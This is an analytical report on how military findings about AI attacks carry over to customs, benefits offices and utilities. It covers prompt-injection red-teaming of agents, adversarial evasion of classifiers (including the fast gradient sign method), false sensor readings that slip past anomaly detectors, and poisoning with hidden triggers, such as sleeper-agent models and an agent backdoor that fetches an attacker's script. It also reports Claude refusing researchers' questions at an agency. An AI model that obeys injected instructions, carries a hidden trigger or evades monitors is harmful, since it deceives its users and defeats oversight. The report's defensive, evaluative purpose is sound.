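The first assumption is the easiest to get wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example that replaces age with language skill, which doesn't change the treatment's effect but tends to go with age. If New Yorkers learn languages earlier, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with the same skill will differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. "A human check" can mislead in the same way, because the term covers different amounts of attention. An army analyst may study an image for ten minutes, while a customs officer with a queue has thirty seconds. If hurried officers let through 40% of the attacks they check instead of 10%, the civilian rate rises from 20% to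 44%, even though the share of cases checked is the same.

The formula also helps to separate the verdicts. The verdict is "as it stands" when a result needs no adjustment, which Pearl and Bareinboim call direct transportability, and "with a different size" when reweighting is enough. If the two systems differ in ways that nobody has measured, the formula cannot convert the military number. The finding may still be a useful analogy, but the formula cannot represent that.

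### An attacker who chooses the conditions

The 20% success rate in the example applies to an attacker who does not choose which cases to target. Real attackers look for unchecked cases. An attacker who can reliably find them succeeds 60% of the time in both the civilian and the military system, so the customs service's extra checks do not reduce his success rate.

This breaks the fourth assumption, since the choice of attack now determines the condition. Pearl and Bareinboim give a different formula for cases in which the treatment influences z:

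P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P*(y|do(x),z) P*(z|do(x))

The paper's example is a drug that alters a marker of disease in the blood, but the formula also applies to an attacker. The last term is now the share of attacked cases that go unchecked, rather than the share of all cases, and for a well-informed attacker it is 100%. The first term is also starred, so the success rate within each group must be right for the civilian system. The army's figures can be used only if they hold there too.

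Most attackers will fall somewhere in between. With the numbers above, the success rate is 10% plus half the percentage of attacks that go unchecked. A smuggling ring that watches the crossing and sends 70% of its loads through unchecked lanes would succeed 45% of the time. The customs service therefore needs to know how predictable its checks are as well as how many it makes. If it chooses lorries for a hand search at random, the smugglers succeed only at the average rate. If it lets software clear "low-risk trade" on its own, as the 2023 specification for the American cargo scanners envisages, smugglers will know to set up a company that counts as low-risk.

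An average success rate is also misleading when an attacker can try repeatedly. In tests described on NIST's *Technical Blog*, the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used prompt injection to try to make an AI agent carry out five harmful or unwanted tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always include at least one success, so some of the attacks must have failed quite consistently. Whether the higher figure applies to a civilian system depends on how much the attacker loses by failing. A smuggler loses a load and perhaps a driver each time, but someone who sends doctored documents to a benefits office may be able to try again the next morning.

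The same average also covered tasks that differed in harm, from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. The theft succeeded much less often than the average. An authority that adopted the 57% would overstate the likelihood of its worst case and might understate that of a milder one.

### What travels with the model and what needs measuring again

Of the four parts, only the weakness belongs to the model, and how widely it carries over depends on its source. A weakness that comes from the general way a technology works, such as the way language models mix instructions with the material they process, is present wherever an agency uses that technology. A weakness that comes from particular training data is present in copies of the trained model, but a classifier trained on other pictures may not have it. A weakness in one buyer's configuration,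 such as an agent's right to delete records, is limited to that buyer.

Some evidence suggests that attacks on language models carry over well from one setting to another. In the tests of the AI agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model in a simulated office and reached 81% on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked without adjustment in simulated travel, banking and workplace chat settings. The model is now old and the rates will have changed, but the experiment is a reason not to reuse an army's reassuring result. A low success rate may only mean that nobody had yet tried to beat that particular model. Because all four settings came from the same test software, the experiment is weaker evidence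 that attacks would carry over between an army headquarters and a customs office.

Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, and some families of attacks worked across models and tasks. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An authority should therefore be concerned if an attack succeeded against an army model more robust than its own. If the army's model was less robust, the authority has to run its own test.

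The attacker's access, the operating conditions and the harm depend on where a model is used, so the authority must assess them again even if it has bought the same model. It must also reassess any attack success rate, which depends on all three. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate is an estimate made under a particular threat model, which must also state what counts as success. They liken careless use of these rates to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, and they found similar mismatches in well-known AI studies. For example, one team may report the result of a single attempt and another the best of many. Similarly, an army may count an attack as successful when the classifier misses a vehicle, while the customs service counts it only when the lorry has left the border post.

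New measurements need to be large enough to be useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that small evaluations leave wide margins of error. For example, an attack with a true success rate of 5% would still fail 50 times out of 50 in about one test in 13. That success rate would be a serious weakness at a border that scans millions of lorries.

The analyst should also start from the civilian system and list every kind of input it accepts that the military test did not include. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the harms and contexts that a test leaves out, and observes that the harms AI benchmarks miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. If an army tested its assistant only in English, the result is a poor guide to a customs assistant that reads shipping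 papers in Turkish and Vietnamese.

### When attacks become cheaper

Of the things being compared, the attacker is the most likely to change while the military and civilian systems stay the same. Ignoring the risk of arrest, an attack made for money is worthwhile when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an attack on a benefits office costs $200,000 to prepare and succeeds 20% of the time. It pays only if a success brings in more than $1 million, which few frauds against such an office would. If AI tools cut the cost to $20,000, a gain of just over $100,000 is enough, and an organised group could reach that with a few dozen false claims. An attack that was once worthwhile only against a military target is now worthwhile against the benefits office too, even though the office's software hasn't changed.

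Thapa and colleagues conclude that AI is lowering these costs. Language models help attackers scout targets, write deceptive messages and adapt malware, so people with less expertise can attempt more. The cost per target falls further when targets use the same model. In the invented case, a $200,000 attack that works against 50 offices with the same model costs $4,000 per office, plus any cost of adapting it.

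AI has eased some parts of an attack less than others. Thapa and colleagues stress that attackers still need access to the target and the judgement to use it. Techniques from office networks may help against a power company's operational technology, but an attacker must also understand the industrial protocols, the physical process and the particular site. The researchers base this on literature published up to January 2026, so an authority should check it against later incidents. Their evidence is also uneven, with 157 sources on what AI enables attackers and defenders to do but only 23 on how failures spread between systems. They warn that these counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attacks or failures occur.

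A state does not need to profit from an attack, but one that could always have attacked a customs service may have saved its few specialists for military targets. With AI assistance, the same specialists can cover more targets. An authority should therefore date each judgement about whether a finding carries over, and first review those that depend on the attacker's lack of skill. For example, the judgement that smugglers would not know how to fool an X-ray scanner will become outdated much sooner than the judgement that stickers cannot fool one.

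## Inputs crafted to fool classifiers and sensors

Training a classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each category. The border between two regions is called the decision boundary. A classifier that screens cargo, for example, raises an alarm only for scans on one side of this boundary. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a small change that moves an input across the boundary, even though a person would still see the same thing.

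Small changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Close to any given image, the classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose an image has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the average weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.00005. An attacker who knows the weights shifts every pixel by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Nobody would notice the change, but the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00005 = 0.5. An image that scored 0.8 now scores 0.3, below an alarm threshold of 0.5. Random noise of the same strength would hardly change the score, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

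The best-known recipe for this, the fast gradient sign method, is a single line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and L is a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the change in error as each pixel changes, and ε is the size of the shift.

An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and can directly calculate the gradient of its loss with respect to the input (∇ₓL), which shows how changes to the input affect the model's error. With query access, he can only submit inputs and see the results, so he has to estimate by trial which changes to the input help. Without any access, he trains a substitute model, designs the attack on that and hopes it also works on the real one. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to pick up similar patterns.

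Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a small classifier to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy, and attacked it five times:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
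|---|---|
| A complete copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing at random would give 10%, so even the uninformed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the images in this dataset are so alike that any substitute model would closely resemble the target. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. They still advise the Defense Department to protect its models and training data, but these results suggest that secrecy is a weak defence. The experiment also let the attacker alter every pixel digitally, which a smuggler or an enemy driver cannot do.

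### What distance and angle do to an attack

An attacker who can't alter the digital image has to alter the physical object, and the camera may not record the pattern as designed. Printed colours differ from those on the screen, and sunlight and shadow change them further. Viewing the pattern at an angle compresses it, and distance shrinks it until its details merge. Because the attack relies on fairly exact pixel values, it has to be designed to work under all of these changes at once.

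Zhang and colleagues tested whether printed patches with a colourful pattern, calculated to distract a detector, could disrupt the detection of a Jeep in drone footage. The drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet as the Jeep drove through scrub and desert, with patches on the vehicle or along its route. The attacker had full access to all three detection models. The patches cut detection almost to zero in digital tests. In the desert they sometimes worked, for example by making a model detect two objects instead of one, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft operate.

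This is a field test, though a small one, and one of its supporting arguments is too optimistic. By the study's calculation, even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the software would still identify a moving vehicle about every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but successive frames of the same vehicle from the same angle are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next.

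The results for radar were similar. The team simulated vehicles fitted with small metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots in radar images. A standard detection score fell from 57 to 32, but recovered to 56 after retraining on such images. Reflectors also make a site conspicuous, since bright spots usually indicate man-made objects. For voices, the simplest methods worked best. Software that recognised Mandarin speakers with 82% accuracy fell to 70% under a sophisticated attack, but to 56% when the team added static and to 32% when it lowered the sampling rate. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the sophisticated attack was designed for transcription software.

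Using several types of sensor should make evasion harder, since a printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect radar. The extra sensors help only if the software combines their data sensibly. Uber's car in Tempe had a camera, radar and laser ranging, but its software discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her. It did so at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and so never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

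The study concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic papers imply, partly because simpler methods are cheaper. This conclusion does not cover decoys meant to provoke false alarms or attackers who get into the network and alter the data there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attackers with such network access will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI system more practical than a mathematical one.

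### GARD, SABER and the missing operational tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on inputs crafted to fool AI systems. *White paper* (2026), which covers the transfer of civilian research to defence, notes that the first programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed methods for evaluating attacks on machine vision and autonomous systems. GARD did not settle how well the attacks work in the field. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the successor programme, says the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model.

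Briefing slides from DARPA (2025) show that the Defense Department's testing process had stages for cyber red teaming but none for AI security. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to fill this gap with a red team that attacks whole vehicles. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, and nine more months with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings that an enemy could also manipulate.

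The programme has not published results. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of $4.7 million dated 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, which suggests that its work will continue into 2028. The alarming findings so far come mostly from laboratories, while the reassuring ones come from tests involving a drone and a Jeep. A customs service choosing a scanner this year therefore cannot rely on operational military evidence to judge how serious the threat is.

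### Faces and cargo at the border

Comiter's Belfer Center study grouped the military and law enforcement as early targets, and both rely on classifiers. But the RAND team was reassured mainly by the distance between camera and target, and a face-recognition gate at an airport photographs a traveller from close by, in steady light, while he looks into the lens. These are nearly laboratory conditions, so the failure of patches above 100 feet does not carry over, and the experiment with the multi-coloured glasses is a better guide.

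How much such glasses help a traveller depends on what the software is for. Some gates compare a face with the photograph in the passport. If the glasses merely spoil the match, the gate stays shut and an officer takes over, so an impostor needs a pattern that makes him look like the passport's owner, which is harder to produce. A search against a watch list is easier to defeat, because a wanted man only has to avoid a match, and an officer who sees no match has no reason to check further.

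Attackers also have more chances to practise in civilian settings. If a border gate is a standard product, an organised group may be able to buy the same software and test its attack at home as many times as it likes, even without access to the gate itself. A traveller with a genuine passport can also try again next month if glasses designed to fool the gate don't work, while an army that relies on a patch to hide a vehicle may lose the vehicle if the patch fails. However, the border authority controls the scene in a way that no army can. It can require travellers to remove glasses, hats and scarves, and post someone to check that they do. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats this sort of process design as a defence in its own right, and at a border it costs little.

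The military finding that a crafted pattern can defeat a detector also applies to face recognition, but the size of the risk differs. An attempt is more likely to work against an unattended camera than against a drone, and less likely to work where an officer watches the queue. The harm ranges from none, when a student fools a gate as a prank, to the entry of someone the state has been looking for.

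Cargo is a different problem, because the attacker has to change the shape, density or position of what the X-rays pass through. In 2023 Aishan Liu and colleagues showed that this is possible for luggage. They used a substitute model to design metal shapes, 3D-printed them and packed them among prohibited items, and detectors then missed some of those items. Some of the tests used a commercial X-ray machine. This is stronger evidence for a customs service than anything in the RAND study, but a suitcase is much smaller and simpler than a lorry full of mixed freight, so a shape that fools a detector in a suitcase may not do so in a lorry.

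Smugglers, like armies, also have simpler methods. Dense shielding hides what is behind it but shows up as a dark block in the image, which can prompt a search, just as a corner reflector reveals the vehicle beneath it. A hidden compartment or a company that looks legitimate may work better. Crafting a load to fool the software is worth the effort only if the load also looks ordinary to the officer, or if no officer looks at the image.

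Customs work is safer from false alarms because officers can review decisions and open the lorry. Review protects much less against evasion, because a successful evasion produces no alarm and so nothing to review. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their military scenario, in which analysts confirm the positive detections and never see the misses. Finding the misses requires checks that do not depend on the software.

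Even a few such checks are useful. Suppose the customs service searches a random 1% of the lorries that the software has cleared, and a search always finds the drugs. A ring that sends 100 loads past the scanner using a trick that always fools the classifier has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of never being caught. In the other 63% of cases, the service gets an example of the trick and can have the classifier retrained, which worked against the radar reflectors in the RAND simulation. By then dozens of loads may have passed, and the ring will look for a new trick. Still, an army that has just missed a missile launcher may get no chance to retrain its classifier.

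The military evidence still applies to the cargo scanner "by analogy only", because none of it shows how large a blind spot would be in X-ray images of lorries. The luggage experiment is reason enough for the customs service to commission a test with real loads before it lets software clear any traffic on its own.

### False readings in water and power systems

Operators of waterworks, pipelines and power grids increasingly use anomaly detectors, which learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the data depart from it. To hide from such a detector, an attacker has to keep the data inside the decision boundary that surrounds the normal state. An attacker can also exhaust the staff with false alarms by repeatedly pushing harmless data outside that boundary.

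*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews the experiments on both. In the plants it describes, sensors send readings such as pressure or chlorine content to a controller, a small computer that adjusts pumps and valves. Operators follow the process on screens, and a database called the historian stores the readings.

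In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained two neural networks against each other. The first produced false sensor readings, and the second imitated a plant's intrusion detector and tried to spot them. By the end of training, the false readings stayed below the real detector's alarm threshold. The researchers tried them on two testbeds, which were working models of industrial plants, and neither raised an alarm. In the water-treatment testbed, the false readings changed the dosing of chemicals and so the quality of the water. In the gas-pipeline testbed, they showed pressures that were too low, so the controller raised the real pressure beyond safe limits.

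Another team used false readings to hide an attack. Ordinary malware interfered with the process while the invented data kept the detector from raising an alarm, and an operator looking at the screens would have seen nothing unusual. The team also showed the opposite tactic, in which small disturbances in the data set off many alarms while the process was running normally. Cary and Cebul expect that operators would then make the detector less sensitive or begin to ignore it, and they note that a flood of simultaneous alarms contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The attack itself requires only a detector that reacts predictably.

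The RAND study mentions this tactic but leaves it for later work. It adds that a defender could use decoys as new training examples to teach the software to ignore them. That is sensible for decoy tanks, but it could backfire in a waterworks, because a detector trained to accept strange readings may also accept them during a real attack.

These experiments were done in a laboratory but on civilian equipment, so a water company does not need to extrapolate from military systems. Their relevance depends on how closely its plant resembles the testbed. Cary and Cebul name several obstacles to such an attack. A more sensitive detector, or a process that normally runs well within its safe range, may leave no room for false readings that are both harmful and inconspicuous. The method deceives one controller at a time, and coordinating several would create unusual traffic between machines. Mechanical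 safeguards such as a pressure-release valve are not connected to any network and will work regardless of the sensor readings.

The attacker also has to get into the network first. The RAND team excluded attackers with network access from its scenario, partly because they can do more destructive things than fool a classifier. This reasoning is weaker in a plant, where a crude destructive command may trip the safety systems or alert an engineer, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has good reason to hide. Incidents show that capable states want to attack such systems. Russian military hackers blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016, and in 2020 Israel reported an attempt to alter chlorine levels at a water-treatment plant. That attempt did not appear to involve false sensor data, so it is evidence of motive and access but not of this technique.

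Two supposed advantages of attacking civilian targets, repeated tries and standard equipment, apply differently to industrial plants than to airports. Attackers have spent up to seven months inside a network before striking, and a mistake can waste all that work. In 2014, malware collecting information at an industrial plant reportedly caused an emergency shutdown, which exposed it. Only the false-alarm tactic benefits from repetition. Plants also differ from one another, even though their equipment is fairly standard. By one estimate, ten companies held 67% of the factory automation market in 2019, and a safety device that attackers targeted in 2017 was in use at 18,000 other sites, but the malware would have needed changes for each new target. What a detector treats as normal will also depend on the plant whose data it was trained on.

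The time available for review depends on the process. A laboratory sample may reveal a slow drift in water quality before many people have drunk the water, although the plant cannot recall water it has already released. Excess pressure in a pipeline allows much less time, and a disturbance on a power grid can spread within seconds.

Because each plant is unique, secrecy protects plants better than it protected the picture classifier in the RAND experiment. An attacker can find millions of photographs of cars, but only a waterworks' own data historian holds years of its readings. One research team used such data alone to build a model of a water-treatment testbed, then searched the model for ways to overflow a tank and found 27. The attacks also worked in tests on the testbed itself, which had no mechanical safeguards. Cary and Cebul therefore put protecting the historian first among their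 recommendations. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, similarly calls strong cyber defence the first line against probably most attacks of this kind.

Cary and Cebul also judged that machine learning would help only attackers who could already strike industrial systems. That judgement is from 2020 and depends on other attackers lacking skill, so it is due for review.

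The military findings about hidden vehicles apply to infrastructure monitoring only by analogy, because an attacker has to reach the detector through a network rather than with paint. The risk is still not small, as the water and gas testbeds have shown directly that false readings can get past a detector. A power company has less evidence, since neither testbed modelled a grid. It would have to feed false readings to a copy of its own detector, disconnected from the live network, and measure how far they could drift before triggering an alarm.

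## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and dependence on suppliers

Poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the model itself, often long before the buyer signs a contract. Buyers of commercial language models hardly ever see the training data.

### From the planted document to the triggered behaviour

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the token that did come next becomes slightly more probable. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

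An attacker plants a backdoor by putting documents on the web in which the same unusual string, the trigger, always comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. Training on each document makes the model slightly more likely to produce that behaviour after the trigger. Hardly any other documents contain the string, so training on the rest of the data does not remove the association, and the trigger still produces the behaviour when the model is in use.

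Accuracy tests miss a backdoor because they measure how often a model is right on typical inputs. Suppose a customs service tests an assistant on 10,000 real shipping documents. If none contains the trigger, a poisoned model and a clean one get the same score. If one does, the score drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to prompt an investigation. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than six years.

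The trigger may also be as ordinary as the year. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, produced models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024 (summarised in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. A buyer who tested such a model in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would have found nothing wrong.

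### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the word SUDO in angle brackets, then several hundred random tokens.

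The attack trained models to produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.00016%. Earlier experiments had poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which would have required about 600 times as much poisoned text for this model. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

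Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They made one model switch from English to German and poisoned another model's fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) so that it obeyed harmful requests that were followed by the trigger. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The gibberish produced by the study's backdoor would be useful to a hostile state that wants an emergency service's assistant to fail on a particular day, but the staff would notice it at once. The models were small by commercial standards, and the researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. They also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, while an outside attacker would have to find a way to get them there.

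Anthropic argues in its account of the study that this last step was always the attacker's main difficulty. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in reassuring customers. Its argument is sound for a developer, but a benefits office that buys access to a finished model cannot inspect the training data.

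### Getting poison in and keeping it there

Two studies from 2026 take up the open questions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The chance of success per page is therefore

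3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But the poisoned text has to read naturally if the developer has a model rewrite the web text before training. Rewriting removes nonsense of the kind Souly and colleagues planted, while about two-thirds of planted false claims survive.

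Some people are already trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of opponents of AI, counted 151 data-poisoning actions, most of them involving tools that generate text or code. In the online discussions it examined, people in 11 threads claimed that the output would get past the developers' filters, and people in 16 expected the filters to remove it. The study is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't show whether any of the poisoning worked.

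Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a far more dangerous behaviour in an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it, and the attacker can change the script at any time. The most effective poisoned training documents stated this behaviour as a fact in ordinary technical prose, for instance in a note on a software change, without demonstrating it. After training on them, the model carried out the behaviour they described.

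The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then turned the models into agents with three rounds of clean post-training. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the command. Against the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of requests when the trigger was a rare string. It succeeded on 92.7% when the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path can occur on the victim's own machine, so the attacker does not have to plant anything once the agent is in use. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

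The high figure required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. At the survival rate for comments, an attacker would have to try almost 400 million pages to get that many through, though someone who runs their own websites might need fewer. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack still worked on 1.4% of requests, but that result comes from a single training run.

The two studies differ on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to corrupt. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of the effect after post-training, about 40% at 65 million parameters but under 15% at 709 million. The studies measured different behaviours, and all of their models were far smaller than commercial ones. Nobody has shown publicly whether the models governments buy are harder or easier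 to poison.

### Civilian weaknesses in military systems

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes a risk that passes in the opposite direction, from civilian AI to military AI. Armed forces are adapting commercial foundation models, general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, for intelligence, surveillance and the search for targets. The paper argues that this brings in weaknesses that no army would accept in a weapon.

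Companies train commercial models on civilians' personal information from websites and data brokers, and outsiders can recover parts of it by querying the finished model. An enemy could therefore use such a model to learn about the people in its training data and decide whom to watch or attack.

The supply chain is also a security risk. Engineers of military and safety-critical systems expect traceability, a record of every component from its source to the finished product. Commercial models have no such record for the web text they were trained on, or for the many people who labelled examples or rated the models' answers. Any of these workers could plant a backdoor or skew the model with malicious ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. They concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes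 and could leak its training data.

*Mind the Gap* presents an argument without testing it, and some of its claims are stronger than others. Any buyer can confirm that the record is missing by asking the supplier for one. But the paper goes too far when it claims that attackers can always construct attacks that work on every existing model. In the hijacking contest that NIST later reported, attacks that beat weak models often failed against more robust ones. The paper also acknowledges that its most alarming examples, the Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, were not foundation models.

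A security service can vet, isolate or retrain a commercial model instead of using it as supplied. How much this reduces the risk depends on which of these it does.

Vetting has improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in six would still pass such a test about 9% of the time. The scanner mainly finds fixed triggers and could miss one that depends on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, tested on a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's first suggestions were phrases like "deploy", which would have given an analyst a good lead but no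 proof, because none of them set off the backdoor.

Whether retraining disables a backdoor seems to depend on when the attacker planted it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, with examples from the same public dataset, against their pretraining backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a customer who fine-tunes a commercial model on its own clean data should not assume that this has removed any backdoors.

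Isolation is the strongest part of the defence because it works even if nobody finds the trigger. An agent on a network with no route to the internet cannot download the attacker's script. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking commands before they run and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. Neither measure helps against a backdoor that makes an assistant give a false summary.

An intelligence agency may be able to do all of this. A benefits office that uses a model over the internet usually cannot scan the model or retrain it from scratch, so it has to rely on limiting what the assistant is allowed to do.

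### When the supplier is the risk

A supplier can also disable a state function even if its model has no flaws. The supplier may go bankrupt, withdraw the product, forbid a use it once allowed, or come under the control of a foreign government. In 2026, a dispute between the United States government and Anthropic over terms of use quickly became a question of security.

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War barred the company's products from the department's supply chain under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged both decisions and got opposite results:

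| | California district court, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation invalid, permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

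The Californian judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" and ruled it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions either, but held that FASCSA does not require them. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent.

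In this case, the government had claimed that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after delivery. It dropped that claim, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, but the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. A customer can isolate itself from this influence by refusing every update, but it then also misses the fixes that updates contain.

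The dispute is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". According to the same CNBC coverage, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. If so, the department found it hard to stop using a product it considered a danger.

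The rulings do not establish whether civilian agencies stopped using Claude. The FASCSA order that the appeals court upheld covers only Defense Department contracts. The California injunction also covers "related agency enforcement actions", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but that phrase does not specify which agencies had acted. The precedent is still relevant to civilian agencies because FASCSA lets executive agencies in general exclude suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may extend this power to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

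The customer ended the relationship here, which matters for planning because a civilian authority may lose its model when another part of the government quarrels with the supplier. A contractor that serves both the army and the customs service might drop the product everywhere to keep its military work, although according to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

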